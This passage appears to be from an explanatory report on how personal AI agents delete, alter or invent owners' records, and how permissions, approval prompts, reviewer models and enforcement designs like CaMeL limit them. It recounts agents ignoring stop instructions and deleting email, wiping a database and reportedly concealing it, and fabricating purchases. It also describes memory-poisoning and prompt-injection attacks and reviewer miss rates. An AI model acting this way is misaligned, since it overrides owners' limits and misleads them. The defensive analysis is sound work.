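An agent can also damage records while doing a job its owner authorised. The owner gets no notice when a file changes, whereas an unwanted payment shows up on a bank statement. The damage takes four main forms, all of which could arise while an agent deals with the plumber.

| Damage | Example | Why the owner may miss it |
|---|---|---|
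| Deletion | The agent tidies the mailbox and removes the plumber's quote | Nobody looks for the quote until there is a dispute |
| Silent alteration | While adding the deposit to a household budget, the agent changes last month's gas bill | The file still opens and looks complete |
| Invented record | The agent reports a deposit that it never paid | A false report looks the same as a true one |
| Poisoned memory | The agent saves a wrong account number for the plumber in its notes | The note has no effect until the next payment |

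### How OpenClaw deleted Summer Yue's email

In February 2026 Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, asked OpenClaw to go through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. Her instruction ended with "don't action until I tell you to" (quoted from her posts in Willison, 2026), but the agent started deleting messages. Yue was away from her computer, so she asked it from her phone what it was doing, and in the next three minutes she told it to stop three times. It kept running commands, including one meant to trash everything older than 15 February that was not on its list of emails to keep. Yue ran to her Mac mini and shut down the processes there.

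Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports the loss of hundreds of emails, but AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* describes only an attempt to delete them.

Yue blamed compaction, which happens when a long session nears the limit of the model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. The client then has a model summarise the session, discards the original text and continues from the summary. Yue had used the same workflow for weeks on a small test inbox without trouble. Her real inbox was big enough to trigger compaction, and she concluded that the summary had left out her instruction to wait.

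She was not certain this was the whole cause. Before the incident, she had removed the instructions to "be proactive" that she found in OpenClaw's files, but she thought she might have missed one.

An experiment modelled on her case supports her explanation. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave an agent an inbox to review and told it not to act until the user said so. The agent ran on gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. After compaction, the researchers sent a message such as "continue", which did not authorise any deletion. In 100 sessions, the agent never deleted an email before compaction, but it did in 30 of them afterwards. In 28 of those 30, the summary had left out the instruction to wait.

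The compaction summary kept the instruction in only 25 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions where the instruction was lost (37%) and in 2 of the 25 where it survived (8%). Repeating the instruction straight after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. In one session, the summary also appears to have turned a request for suggestions into a task of deleting promotional and spam emails.

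In a broader test of several compaction methods, summaries kept an average of 17% of the limits and preferences that users had stated. They kept far more in short sessions, including about 90% in one set a tenth as long. This helps explain why testing an agent on a small inbox is a poor guide to how it will handle a real one. Wang and colleagues also built a program that stores such instructions separately and adds them back after each summary, which raised the share kept to over 90%.

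Stronger models lose instructions too. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested models including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on long coding tasks. In one set of tasks with three rules against cheating, an average of about one rule was missing from the first summary and about two after the tenth. In records of real coding sessions, summaries dropped instructions about how to work and what to leave alone about six times as often as descriptions of what to build. An agent can reread its files to find out what it was building, but a rule the user typed into the chat may not be recorded anywhere else.

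A handover can also mention a restriction without treating it as binding. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) gives an example in which one agent hands a task to another and the handover calls a required security approval a formality. The second agent acknowledges that the approval is missing but asks for the document to be sent anyway.

Coding agents have caused similar losses. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs the software community SaaStr, was testing Replit's coding agent. He had told it to make no more changes without permission, but it ran a command that wiped a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives. Windows Central, which says the agent deleted a company's code base, reports that it then tried to conceal the deletion. The agent later quoted Lemkin's instruction back to him, so a lost instruction is less likely to explain the deletion than in Yue's case.

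### How DELEGATE-52 measures silent alteration

Yue could see that emails were disappearing, but changes inside a document are harder to notice. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measures how such changes build up over a long series of edits. It tests 19 models on DELEGATE-52, a benchmark released in April 2026 that uses real documents from 52 professional domains, including accounting, genealogy, recipes, music notation and Python code.

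A tester normally needs a correct version of the edited document to measure damage. The researchers avoided needing one by choosing edits that a second edit can reverse. In one example, the model splits a non-profit's accounts into separate files by type of expense, then, in a new session, merges them back into a single ledger in date order. A perfect model would end up with the original ledger, so any difference in content counts as damage. Each round trip takes two interactions, and the main test ran ten round trips in a row, for 20 interactions.

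The researchers also wrote a scoring program for each domain, because ordinary text comparison treats harmless and serious changes alike. For a recipe, the ingredients and the steps each make up 40% of the score, and the tips make up 20%. Changing 200 g of butter to 800 g lowers the score considerably, but rewriting 200 g as 0.2 kg has no effect. The table shows how much of the original survived for six of the models.

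| Model | After 2 interactions | After 10 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 86.6% | 80.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 79.5% | 73.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 79.4% | 71.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1% | 73.3% | 64.1% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 86.3% | 55.2% | 45.1% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6% | 18.8% | 14.7% |

The first three, which were frontier models at the time, lost an average of 25% of the content. The average loss for all 19 models was 50%. These losses are based on a weighted score, so they do not mean that a quarter or half of the words were wrong.

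Results depended heavily on the type of document. The researchers called a model ready for a domain if at least 98% of a document's content survived all 20 interactions. Seventeen of the 19 models met this standard for Python code, but even Gemini 3.1 Pro met it in only 11 of the 52 domains. Models did worse on earnings statements and music notation. They generally did better on code than on ordinary prose.

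Weaker models damaged files mainly by deleting content, while frontier models mainly introduced errors into the content they kept. These errors are harder for an owner to spot. For example, a wrong figure in a budget is less obvious than a missing month.

### How small losses compound

If 75% of a document survives *n* equal steps, the share that survives each step is:

0.75^(1/n)

A document that loses a quarter of its content over 20 edits, at a constant rate, keeps about 98.6% of its content at each edit. An owner who checked it after the first edit would find it almost intact and might reasonably stop checking.

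Real losses did not follow a constant rate very closely. The table compares it with the average score of the three frontier models.

| Interactions | Constant rate | Measured average |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 97.2% | 95.1% |
| 10 | 86.6% | 81.8% |
| 20 | 75.0% | 75.2% |

The models did more damage early on than a constant rate would predict, and the loss then slowed. The difference was much larger in a separate, longer run of 100 interactions. GPT-5.4 had preserved 72.9% of the content after 20 interactions and 58.7% after 100, whereas a constant rate would have left only 21% (0.729⁵). The score was still falling at the end of the run. The loss may have slowed because the parts most prone to damage went first. The researchers also repeated the same edits, and a model may do less new damage when it repeats one.

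The averages are also a poor guide to what happens to a single document. About 80% of the total loss came from critical failures, defined as single round trips that lowered the score by at least 10 points. By the end of 20 interactions, 55% of GPT-5.4's runs and 38% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's had had at least one. Many documents therefore came through with little damage, while others lost a large part of their content in a single round trip. Several good edits in a row are weak evidence that the next one will be safe.

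### What the results mean for personal files

The benchmark's edits are harder than many household tasks. Reorganising a whole ledger gives a model more chances to make mistakes than adding one payment, and in the benchmark, splitting, merging and classifying did more damage than local changes to text. Longer documents were also damaged more. After 20 interactions, GPT-5.4 preserved 91.4% of documents of about 1,000 tokens but only 59.9% of those ten times as long.

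Other conditions could make a personal agent do worse. In the main test, the models wrote out the edited files directly. GPT-5.4's final score fell from 71.5% to 68.3% when it had tools to read files, write them and run code, as an agent would. The tools were basic, and a well-designed client might do better. Removing irrelevant documents raised GPT-5.4's score to 77.8%, and a personal mailbox or documents folder is full of such material.

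Photos fared much worse than text in a small additional test. None of the nine image models preserved two-thirds of the original after two interactions, and the best preserved only about 30% after 20 interactions.

All these models are now several releases old. OpenAI's score rose from 14.7% with GPT-4o to 71.5% with GPT-5.4, released 16 months later, so current models would probably do better still. But *DocOps*, a benchmark published in July 2026, found that agents still often damaged formulas, validation rules, bookmarks or protected text elsewhere in the document while making the requested change. They also accepted results that looked right without checking that the document still worked.

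An owner can even cause damage by complaining about correct work. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) tests agents with false accusations of error. In one case, a company had moved its system logs to a new server because the old one no longer accepted them. The new server was losing some data, and a user asked the agent to make the logs arrive reliably. MiniMax-M2.7 switched them back to the old server and then confirmed that the setting was in place. A newer model, MiniMax-M3, first read the records, saw that the old server had closed, and kept the correct setting.

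Asking another model to check the finished file may not help much. Laban and colleagues compared documents using GPT-5.4 and several general similarity measures, but none explained more than a quarter of the variation in the scores from the purpose-built programs. For a budget, checking that last month's totals have not changed may be more reliable than asking a model whether the file looks right.

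### Purchases that never happened

Paul reports that Muse supplied made-up details about purchases, in addition to the messages that Meta employees took for account mix-ups. In these cases, the agent produced what looked like a new record rather than changing an existing one.

According to Constantin, a member of Meta's Superintelligence team suggested to colleagues in early November that Muse appeared to be making up messages in response to built-in prompts that push it to engage users between sessions. The employee wrote that these messages tended to be about uncomfortable subjects such as money and security. Ma adds that they included updates on people's Bitcoin balances. If this explanation is right, the problem is partly due to a product decision to prompt the model for messages even when there is no news, and Meta could reduce it by changing the prompts.

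Another employee said that Muse had booked a non-refundable Airbnb stay without permission. An unexpected message about an order could therefore mean either that the agent invented the order or that it really spent the money. To find out which, the owner has to check with the shop or the bank, which keeps its own record of the transaction.

Invented information does more harm once an agent puts it in a file. Lemkin reported that Replit's agent had filled a database with 4,000 people who did not exist. If a personal agent added an invented order to a household budget, the owner might use the total to decide what they could afford, long after the message about the order had disappeared from view.

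### How a false note affects later sessions

A language model does not remember earlier sessions by itself, so the client saves notes, such as the owner's preferences and summaries of past tasks, and includes relevant ones in what it later sends to the model. The owner then does not have to repeat, for example, that they prefer morning appointments. But a false note can affect every later task in which the client includes it.

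Suppose the agent has saved a note that the plumber has changed banks, with a new account number. The number is wrong, either because the agent confused two plumbers or because an attacker planted text in an email. Six months later, the owner asks the agent to pay the plumber again. The client adds the note to the request, and the model uses the number because it appears to come from the agent's own past work. Searching the mailbox for malicious messages would not fix the problem, since the email may no longer exist.

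In September 2024, the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that planted text could make ChatGPT save an instruction in its memory, which then caused the Mac app to send the user's later conversations to his server. OpenAI blocked the route the data took, but planted text could still create false memories.

An attacker can also write to an agent's memory without getting the model to save anything. *MalTool* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studies malicious tools. Tools are add-ons that an agent can run to do part of a task. Like the code in an OpenClaw skill, they typically run with the agent's access to files, which often include the agent's memory. The paper lists 13 kinds of malicious behaviour, including adding false records to the memory and deleting real ones.

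The researchers then asked AI models to write the tools. A separate program checked that each tool did what the attacker wanted and differed from earlier versions, and sent failures back for another attempt. They produced 100 tools for each behaviour, 1,300 in all. A working tool cost an average of 1.3 cents with GPT-4o and 3.3 cents with Claude Opus 4.6. They also hid malicious code in 5,727 real tools that otherwise worked normally. Existing scanners missed many malicious tools and wrongly flagged many harmless ones.

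These results show that an attacker can cheaply produce tools that corrupt an agent's memory. Hu and colleagues did not measure how often an agent would act on a false note in a later session, which would depend on whether the client retrieved the note and whether the model compared it with other information, such as the account number on the plumber's latest invoice.

Memory can also help preserve an owner's limits. After deleting Yue's emails, OpenClaw saved a rule that it should show its plan and get explicit approval before acting. A saved rule can survive compaction if the client reloads it afterwards, whereas an instruction typed into the chat may be lost. But a malicious tool that can edit the agent's memory could delete the rule.

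## How well do permissions and approval prompts limit an agent?

Owners can limit an agent by restricting its permissions in advance or by having it show an approval prompt before certain actions. Phones and computers already had both controls for ordinary apps, and companies have mostly adapted them for agents.

### Why permissions made for apps fit agents badly

A permission usually gives one app access to one resource, such as the camera, the contacts list or a folder. According to Apple's *Controlling app access to files in macOS*, apps need the user's consent before they open files in places like Documents, Downloads and the Desktop. Once an app has that consent, macOS does not check why it opens a file or where it sends the contents.

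Permissions are often good enough for ordinary apps, because each app has a fairly narrow purpose. An owner who lets a photo editor open their photos has a good idea of what it will do with them. An agent's job changes with each request, so the owner doesn't have a good idea of what it will do with the same access.

Requiring an agent to state its purpose when it asks for a permission would not help much. iPhone apps already have to give a reason when they ask for data such as contacts, but the developer writes the reason and iOS does not check later uses of the data against it. A personal agent could truthfully say it needs the data "to help with your tasks", which rules out almost no uses.

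Apple's App Store guidelines require developers to get permission before they share personal data with another company's AI, as Digital Watch's *New guidelines by Apple curb how apps send user data* reports. Apple applies these guidelines when it reviews apps for its store, so they don't cover Mac software that people download from a developer's own website. They may not cover Muse either, because Meta sends the data to its own model.

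Permission to make payments has the same weakness. *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?* (Wagman, 2026) makes this point in its subtitle, "Authorization to spend is not authorization to judge." A $100 spending limit would let the agent pay the plumber's $80 deposit, but it would also let the agent pay $80 to the wrong plumber.

### Apple's new limits on Full Disk Access

Full Disk Access is a Mac permission that gives an app access to nearly all of the owner's data, including mail, messages and browsing history. On 2 October 2026 Apple warned that giving this access to other companies' software, including AI agents, is a growing risk. Bloomberg's *Apple to Tighten Mac Data Controls in Guard Against AI Agents* (2026) reports that Apple promised controls that would require "very explicit user action". According to *Apple tightens macOS disk access as AI agents become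 more powerful* (Pogorelec, 2026), Apple also warned that a communication app with this access can compromise the privacy of the people the user talks to.

Many apps have Full Disk Access because granting it is usually the simplest fix when an app has trouble opening protected folders. The Eclectic Light Company's *Permissions, privacy and TCC* (2025) warns that this can leave many apps with access they don't need. Until recently, an app with Full Disk Access could also change the Mac's privacy settings. A developer quoted in Tsai's *Golden Gate Application Support Protection* noticed that macOS 27 prevents this by moving the file that stores those settings.

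The promised controls appeared on 16 November in a test version of macOS 27.3. Tsai (2026), in *Full Disk Access in macOS 27.3*, describes what an owner must now do to give an app full access:

1. Open System Settings, click the plus button and find the app on the disk.
2. Decline the default option, "Choose Folders", which limits the app to the folders the owner picks, and click "Bypass System Protections" instead.
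3. Click a separate red "OK" button for each type of data that the app could reach.
4. Click "Turn On Full Disk Access", enter a password and confirm the change.

Apple is also changing the permission that lets one app operate others. In macOS 27.2, a single switch allows an app to send email, edit contacts, record the screen and monitor the keyboard. Version 27.3 splits this into two permissions, one for assistive technology and one for automation, according to *macOS 27.3 Bringing New Privacy and Full Disk Access Controls* (Hackett, 2026). The automation permission lets the owner choose which apps the software can control, such as Mail but not Messages. An owner could therefore leave Signal off Muse's list, but Muse might still see an open chat if it has separate permission to record the screen.

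Owners see the new steps whenever they approve a new permission request, but Apple is leaving existing permissions in force. An agent that was given full access in September will keep it unless the owner changes the permission. Owners may at least get a reminder, because the macOS 27.3 menu bar lists apps with Full Disk Access, according to Viticci (2026), in *macOS 27.3’s Full Disk Access Changes Are Better Than I Feared*.

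The new controls would keep the agent out of the owner's messages and photos during the plumber's errand, but an agent with access to Mail could still read every email. The approval also covers the app rather than the errand, so the agent would keep its access after paying the plumber.

### Developers' objections

Tsai, who develops Mac software, objects most strongly that apps can't take part in the process. An app can't tell macOS which folders it needs or find out which ones the owner chose. It has to send the owner to System Settings with written instructions. If owners are unsure what to choose, Apple advises them to contact the app's developer. Another developer, Kevin Grant, doubts that apps will handle every combination of allowed and blocked folders, or that users will understand the consequences of their choices.

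An ordinary app could easily list the folders it needs if Apple allowed it. An agent often can't identify them until it starts looking. If it could then request another folder, the owner could start with narrow access and widen it as needed. Without such requests, owners have to guess in advance, and many will probably grant too much access.

Tsai also wants a read-only option, so that an app could use data without being able to damage it. This would help with the silent alterations that Laban and colleagues measured, since an agent often needs to read a file it has no reason to change. Read-only access would not keep the contents private, however. Tsai worries less about apps reading his data because he blocks most of them from the internet, but an agent needs the internet to reach a hosted model.

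Other objections are about Apple's motives. In October, Apple said Full Disk Access exists so that backup apps can work. Voorhees (2026), in *Apple Announces Plan to Impose New Full Disk Access Controls*, calls this "nonsense" and lists the apps on his own Mac that have the permission, including a news reader and a football game. He agrees with Apple about the risk from agents but feared that the company would restrict useful software. The test version mostly resolves that concern, because owners can still give any app full access.

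Viticci has some sympathy with the complaint that the warnings suit Apple commercially. Apple's Siri AI has similar access to the Mac but does not go through the same steps or appear in the list of apps with Full Disk Access. It is open to the same kind of attack as other agents, and Scientific American's *Apple’s new Siri can run your digital life. The catch is privacy* notes that its new abilities meet all three of Willison's conditions for data theft. Owners may trust Apple more than Meta with their data, which is a reason to choose Siri, but that trust does not justify leaving Siri off the list.

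### Controls on Android and Windows

Android lets the owner allow or refuse access to each type of data, and the owner can allow access to the camera, microphone and location only once. Screen control and notification access are much broader, but Google has restricted them in some ways. Android 15 hides one-time login codes from most apps that read notifications, which would stop an agent from using them to enter an account. In early 2026 Google also tested blocking apps that are not accessibility tools from using the Accessibility Service when Advanced Protection, an optional high-security mode, is on.

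Google is also giving agents a narrower alternative to controlling the screen. AppFunctions, introduced in Android 16, lets app developers offer agents particular functions, such as creating a calendar entry. An agent that could only create entries would not need to see the rest of the calendar. But many apps don't offer such functions, so Google has also built screen control for its assistant, Gemini. In February 2026, Google said Gemini would work inside a limited set of apps, let the owner watch and take over, and alert the owner before sensitive steps such as a purchase.

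Microsoft has gone further in separating the agent from its owner. In late 2025 it began testing an "agent workspace" in Windows 11, where an agent runs under its own Windows account, so Windows can give it fewer rights than the owner and tell their actions apart. In the December 2025 test version, an agent had to ask before it opened the owner's personal folders, and the owner could always allow access, be asked every time or refuse. The choice covered six folders together, including Documents, Desktop and Pictures, so it was less precise than Apple's folder list.

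The workspace protects owners only from agents that use it. If the owner installs OpenClaw as a conventional Windows program, it can still open the same folders without asking. The Mac protects certain folders from any app that lacks permission, so its folder restrictions are harder for an agent to bypass.

### What OpenAI lets owners control in Dots

OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes Custom Rules, which let owners set preferences for when a dot may act by itself, and a separate check before the dot acts. An owner could write a rule requiring the dot to get approval before giving anyone a home address, as Robb had expected Muse to do. If a model has to interpret the rule, it can still make a mistake that a fixed block in the software would prevent.

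Other limits depend on the type of action. The table is based on OpenAI's help pages, as quoted in Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026).

| Action | What the owner has to do |
|---|---|
| Open a new website | Approve it, if the setting is "Always ask" |
| Sign in with a saved password | Approve the sign-in once; the dot stays signed in until the session expires |
| Make a payment or booking | Approve it, since OpenAI designed the dot to ask first |
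| Transfer money or change a password | Take over and do it personally |

OpenAI advises against the "Always allow" setting for websites. Requiring the owner to transfer money personally is the strongest limit in the table, because a careless click on an approval prompt cannot send it.

Since 2 December, a dot has been able to sign in with a password that its owner keeps in 1Password, a password manager. When the dot reaches a login page, the owner selects the saved login in 1Password, checks the website's address and approves. The model never receives the password, so planted text can't trick it into revealing the password, and the password doesn't end up in the model provider's records of the conversation. 1Password is preparing this service for other agents, including Muse and Claude.

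Hiding the password does not limit what the dot can do after it signs in. An attacker who takes control of a dot already signed in to the owner's mailbox can have it forward emails without knowing the password. The owner approved the sign-in, possibly days earlier, and won't see another sign-in prompt until the session expires. The owner can end the session sooner by clearing the cookies in the dot's browser. The protection also doesn't cover a password the owner pastes into the chat.

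According to Xcelcor, OpenAI concedes that its defences against malicious instructions reduce the risk but "do not eliminate it". Owners also can't view or delete a dot's individual memories. Turning off ChatGPT's memory stops the dot from sharing memories with ChatGPT, but the dot keeps what it has already stored. An owner can therefore stop a dot from reading more data more easily than they can remove what it has already stored.

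### How often people approve without checking

An approval prompt protects the owner only if the owner reads it. When prompts are frequent and nearly always harmless, people start approving them out of habit. Security researchers call this approval fatigue. The best figures on this come from coding agents, whose users may see hundreds of prompts a day.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts, and a later Anthropic post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), gives 97%. Most of the actions were probably safe, so the high approval rate does not prove that people are careless. But the same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude showed them before starting work. Plans come up less often and describe the whole job, which may make them easier to judge than single commands.

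To measure carelessness more directly, Anthropic had a research company hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the software replaced one approval prompt with one for a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were taking part in a study but not what it measured. Only 143 (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

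The testers had less to lose than an owner because they worked in a test environment without their own files. People may also read a request to pay $80 more carefully than a line of code. The 13.6% figure is therefore probably too low for payments by a personal agent. The decline over a session probably applies better to personal agents, because their owners can also get used to approving harmless requests.

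Frequent prompts also lead people to switch them off. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for system commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem with OpenAI's Codex, where frustrated users switch to a mode with no enforced limits. Adding prompts can therefore make an agent less safe if the owner responds by choosing "always allow".

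Apple's new steps for Full Disk Access may avoid some of this, because an owner goes through them once per app rather than once per action. But an owner who has already decided to install the agent may click through the red buttons anyway.

### How a reviewer model replaces the owner

Anthropic and OpenAI now offer a reviewer model, a second model that judges a proposed action before the client carries it out. Anthropic made its version, auto mode, the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans in August 2026. In October it announced that most Claude apps would follow.

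The first version of auto mode, which Anthropic describes in most detail, works like this:

1. The client lets some actions through without review, including reading files and editing files inside the current project.
2. For other actions, the reviewer makes a quick yes-or-no decision, with instructions to block if in doubt.
3. If the quick decision is to block, the reviewer looks again and reasons through the case before deciding.
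4. If it still blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent has to stop and involve the user.

The reviewer sees the user's messages and the actions the agent proposes, but not the agent's explanations or the text it has read. This stops the agent from talking the reviewer into a bad decision, and planted text in an email can't reach the reviewer directly. But the reviewer also lacks information that might matter. If the agent proposes to pay a plumber, for example, the reviewer could not check whether the account number came from the plumber's invoice.

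The second look makes the reviewer less disruptive but less safe. Compared with the quick decision alone, it cut the share of harmless actions blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%, but raised the share of harmful actions missed from 6.6% to 17% in a set of 52 real cases of overreach. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, it might treat a request to "clean up" some work as permission to overwrite its history. Anthropic tried changing the reviewer's instructions, but found no change that did more good than harm.

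OpenAI's reviewer for Codex has reduced interruptions even more sharply. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 actions, of which 9,280 stayed within preset limits and needed no approval. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. After those refusals, the agent found a safer route in four cases and asked the user in three, so the user faced three prompts instead of 720. The figures don't include how many of the 713 approvals were mistakes.

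### Expected misses and false alarms per 1,000 actions

The number of mistakes an owner should expect depends on how many of the agent's actions are harmful in the first place. If *h* is the harmful share, *m* the share of harmful actions the reviewer misses, and *f* the share of harmless actions it blocks, then for 1,000 actions:

expected misses = 1,000 × *h* × *m*

expected false alarms = 1,000 × (1 − *h*) × *f*

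Nobody has measured *h* for personal agents. The table uses three assumed values, with Anthropic's rates of 17% for *m* and 0.4% for *f*.

| Assumed harmful share | Harmful actions | Missed | Blocked correctly | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 4.0 |
| 1% | 10 | 1.7 | 8.3 | 4.0 |
| 5% | 50 | 8.5 | 41.5 | 3.8 |

If 1% of actions are harmful, about one in three of the reviewer's blocks is a false alarm. If only 0.1% are harmful, a reviewer with the same accuracy produces five false alarms in every six blocks. An owner who saw mostly false alarms might start overriding the blocks, so approval fatigue could return in a milder form.

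An agent would take a thousand actions in roughly 50 to 90 tasks, based on the 11 to 19 steps per task that Gu and colleagues measured on phones. If 1% of its actions were harmful, an owner who gave it five tasks a day could expect one or two missed harmful actions every 11 to 19 days. Many steps only read something, though, and the harmful share may be well below 1%.

The miss rate is also uncertain. The test had only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%, and other tests gave very different results. The next table shows what each rate would mean for ten harmful actions.

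| Reviewer and test | Harmful actions missed | Expected misses out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's reviewer, 1,000 invented data thefts | 5.7% | 0.6 |
| Anthropic's reviewer, attacks designed with Apollo Research | 7% | 0.7 |
| Anthropic's reviewer, commands shown to the testers | 11% | 1.1 |
| Anthropic's reviewer, 52 real cases of overreach | 17% | 1.7 |
| Anthropic's reviewer, 128 ambiguous cases | 81% | 8.1 |
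| The 1,053 human testers | 86.4% | 8.6 |

Anthropic worked with Apollo Research, an AI safety company, to find weaknesses in the reviewer. The figure fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic used some of Apollo's attacks to improve the reviewer. Some attacks in the final test were new to Anthropic, so the improvement was not limited to the examples it had seen.

The 81% comes from an outside test whose requests left it unclear how much the user had permitted, according to Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*. Many of the risky actions never reached the reviewer because the agent carried them out by editing files in the project. Anthropic lets such edits through on the grounds that programmers can inspect and reverse them with version control, which keeps earlier versions of each file, but most people have no similar tool for a household budget.

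Personal requests, including the plumber's errand, are often ambiguous in this way. The low miss rates for obvious data theft are probably a poor guide to such cases, and the true miss rate for them may be higher than 17%.

Still, the reviewer did far better than the testers on the commands both saw. It blocked 937 of the 1,053, including 800 that the testers approved. Of the 116 it missed, the testers caught only six. Having a tired person approve every action after the reviewer would therefore have added very little. Careful human review of a few important actions may add much more, and Anthropic still recommends it for high-stakes changes to working systems.

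Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety software had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and may have used each for different work.

A reviewer prevents fewer successful prompt injections when the agent's own model already resists them well. Anthropic paid Trajectory Labs to run 720 attacks, with ten attempts at each of 72 scenarios. Against GPT-5.6 Sol, 19.0% of the attacks succeeded without a reviewer and 5.8% succeeded with OpenAI's reviewer, a reduction of about 70%. Against Anthropic's newest models at the time, an average of 0.09% succeeded without a reviewer and none succeeded with one. The attack designers had optimised the attacks against an older Claude model, and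 OpenAI has since updated its reviewer.

### Predicting what an owner would allow

A reviewer judges whether an action is safe and whether the owner asked for it, but owners also differ in what they are willing to share. Some would let an agent tell a plumber which days they are at home, while others would want to be asked first. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025), Yuhao Wu, Franziska Roesner, Tadayoshi Kohno and colleagues tried to predict what people would choose to share.

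In one study, people decided which data an agent should get in a range of situations. Their decisions depended on the context, but each person was fairly consistent across similar contexts and often agreed with other participants. The researchers then trained a model on these decisions, and it predicted most of them correctly. It did better when it was given even a few of a person's earlier decisions, and better still on the cases where it was most confident. An agent could use such a model to handle predictable requests and prompt the owner only for the rest. Owners would then get fewer prompts and have more reason to read them.

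The model would need good training examples. If a company trained it on Claude Code users' everyday responses to approval prompts, a model that approved everything would match their choices 97% of the time but protect no one. Wu, Roesner and colleagues avoided this problem by asking study participants to consider each decision. A personal agent could similarly ask its owner a few careful questions during set-up, such as who may have their address, and treat later approvals as weaker evidence of what they want.

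## Can surrounding software enforce limits that the model cannot override?

A reviewer model can misjudge an action, and a tired owner can approve one without reading it. Another approach assumes that attackers will sometimes fool the model, and uses ordinary program code to limit which actions the agent can take and where its data can go. If that code allows payments only to three listed accounts, it will block a payment to any other account, even when a malicious email has tricked the model into attempting one.

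In a 1972 report for the US Air Force, James Anderson described this kind of enforcement as a "reference monitor", a part of a computer system that checks programs' attempts to use data. It must check every attempt, be safe from tampering by programs, and be small enough for people to verify. Summer Yue's typed instruction telling OpenClaw to wait was not a limit in this sense, because it was only text in the model's input.

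### How CaMeL separates planning from reading

Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented a well-known design of this kind, CaMeL (short for "capabilities for machine learning"), in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). CaMeL builds on Willison's April 2023 proposal to divide the work between two models (Willison, 2025, *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*). One model plans and can use tools but never sees untrusted text. A second model reads that text and has no tools.

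The DeepMind team found a gap in that proposal. Text planted in an email can't add a step to the plan, but it can make the reading model return a false answer, such as the attacker's address instead of a client's. CaMeL therefore also tracks where each piece of data came from:

1. The planning model receives the owner's request and none of the owner's data. It writes the plan as a short program in a restricted version of Python.
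2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, carries out the plan line by line.
3. When the plan needs a fact from untrusted text, the interpreter gives the text to the reading model, which returns the fact in a set format, such as an email address.
4. The interpreter labels each value with its source and with who may see it. A value derived from another inherits its label. Before each action, the interpreter checks the labels against a set of rules, then allows the action, refuses it or asks the owner.

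For the plumber's errand, the plan might look like this, with `read` standing for a question to the reading model:

```
email   = find_email("quote from the plumber")
free    = get_free_hours("next week")
time    = read("Which offered time suits?", email, free)
amount  = read("How much is the deposit?", email)
account = read("Which account receives it?", email)
reply(email, "Please come at " + time)
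pay(account, amount)
```

Suppose the owner, or the company that makes the agent, has set the following rules.

| Value | Where it came from | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| `time` | The email and the owner's calendar | Send it only to people who may see calendar data |
| `amount` | The email | Ask the owner about anything over $100 |
| `account` | The email | Ask the owner unless the account is on a list of known payees |

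If an attacker's email contains an instruction to forward a password-reset message, the attack fails even if the text misleads the reading model, because the plan has no forwarding step. The attacker could still get the reading model to return a false account number. The label shows that the number came from an email, and the account is not on the list, so the interpreter prompts the owner, who then has to notice that the number is wrong.

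The labels can also block legitimate steps. The agreed time comes partly from the owner's calendar, so the interpreter would not send it to the plumber unless a rule made an exception for appointment times. That exception would have to allow the interpreter to share a free hour on Tuesday but not the name of Monday's medical appointment.

The planning model can also make mistakes. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a follow-up paper, points out that CaMeL's rules can block some unsafe actions even when the plan is bad.

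### What AgentDojo shows about CaMeL

The usual test for these designs is AgentDojo, a benchmark that Debenedetti and other researchers released in 2024. It gives an agent everyday tasks in four settings: banking, the messaging service Slack, travel booking, and an office with email, calendars and shared files. Testers plant an attacker's instructions in the data the agent retrieves, then measure how many of the owner's tasks the agent completes and how often it carries out the attacker's task.

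In a passage Willison quotes, the DeepMind team wrote that CaMeL "effectively solves" AgentDojo and gives strong guarantees against unintended actions and data theft. If the interpreter works correctly, planted text cannot add a step to a finished plan, even in an attack nobody has thought of yet.

But enforced data-flow policies have reduced agents' task completion on the AgentDojo benchmark by up to 30% compared with undefended agents. The benchmark's attacks are also fixed in advance, so the results are weak evidence of how well the policies would stop an attacker who studies the rules and looks for a mistake in them.

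### Progent's rules for individual actions

CaMeL fixes the plan before the agent reads anything. Progent, a system from Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, lets the agent plan as it goes but checks every action against a list of rules. Each rule names a tool and the conditions for using it. A rule for the plumber's deposit could look like this:

```
allow pay when { account == "20417735" and amount <= 80 }
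```

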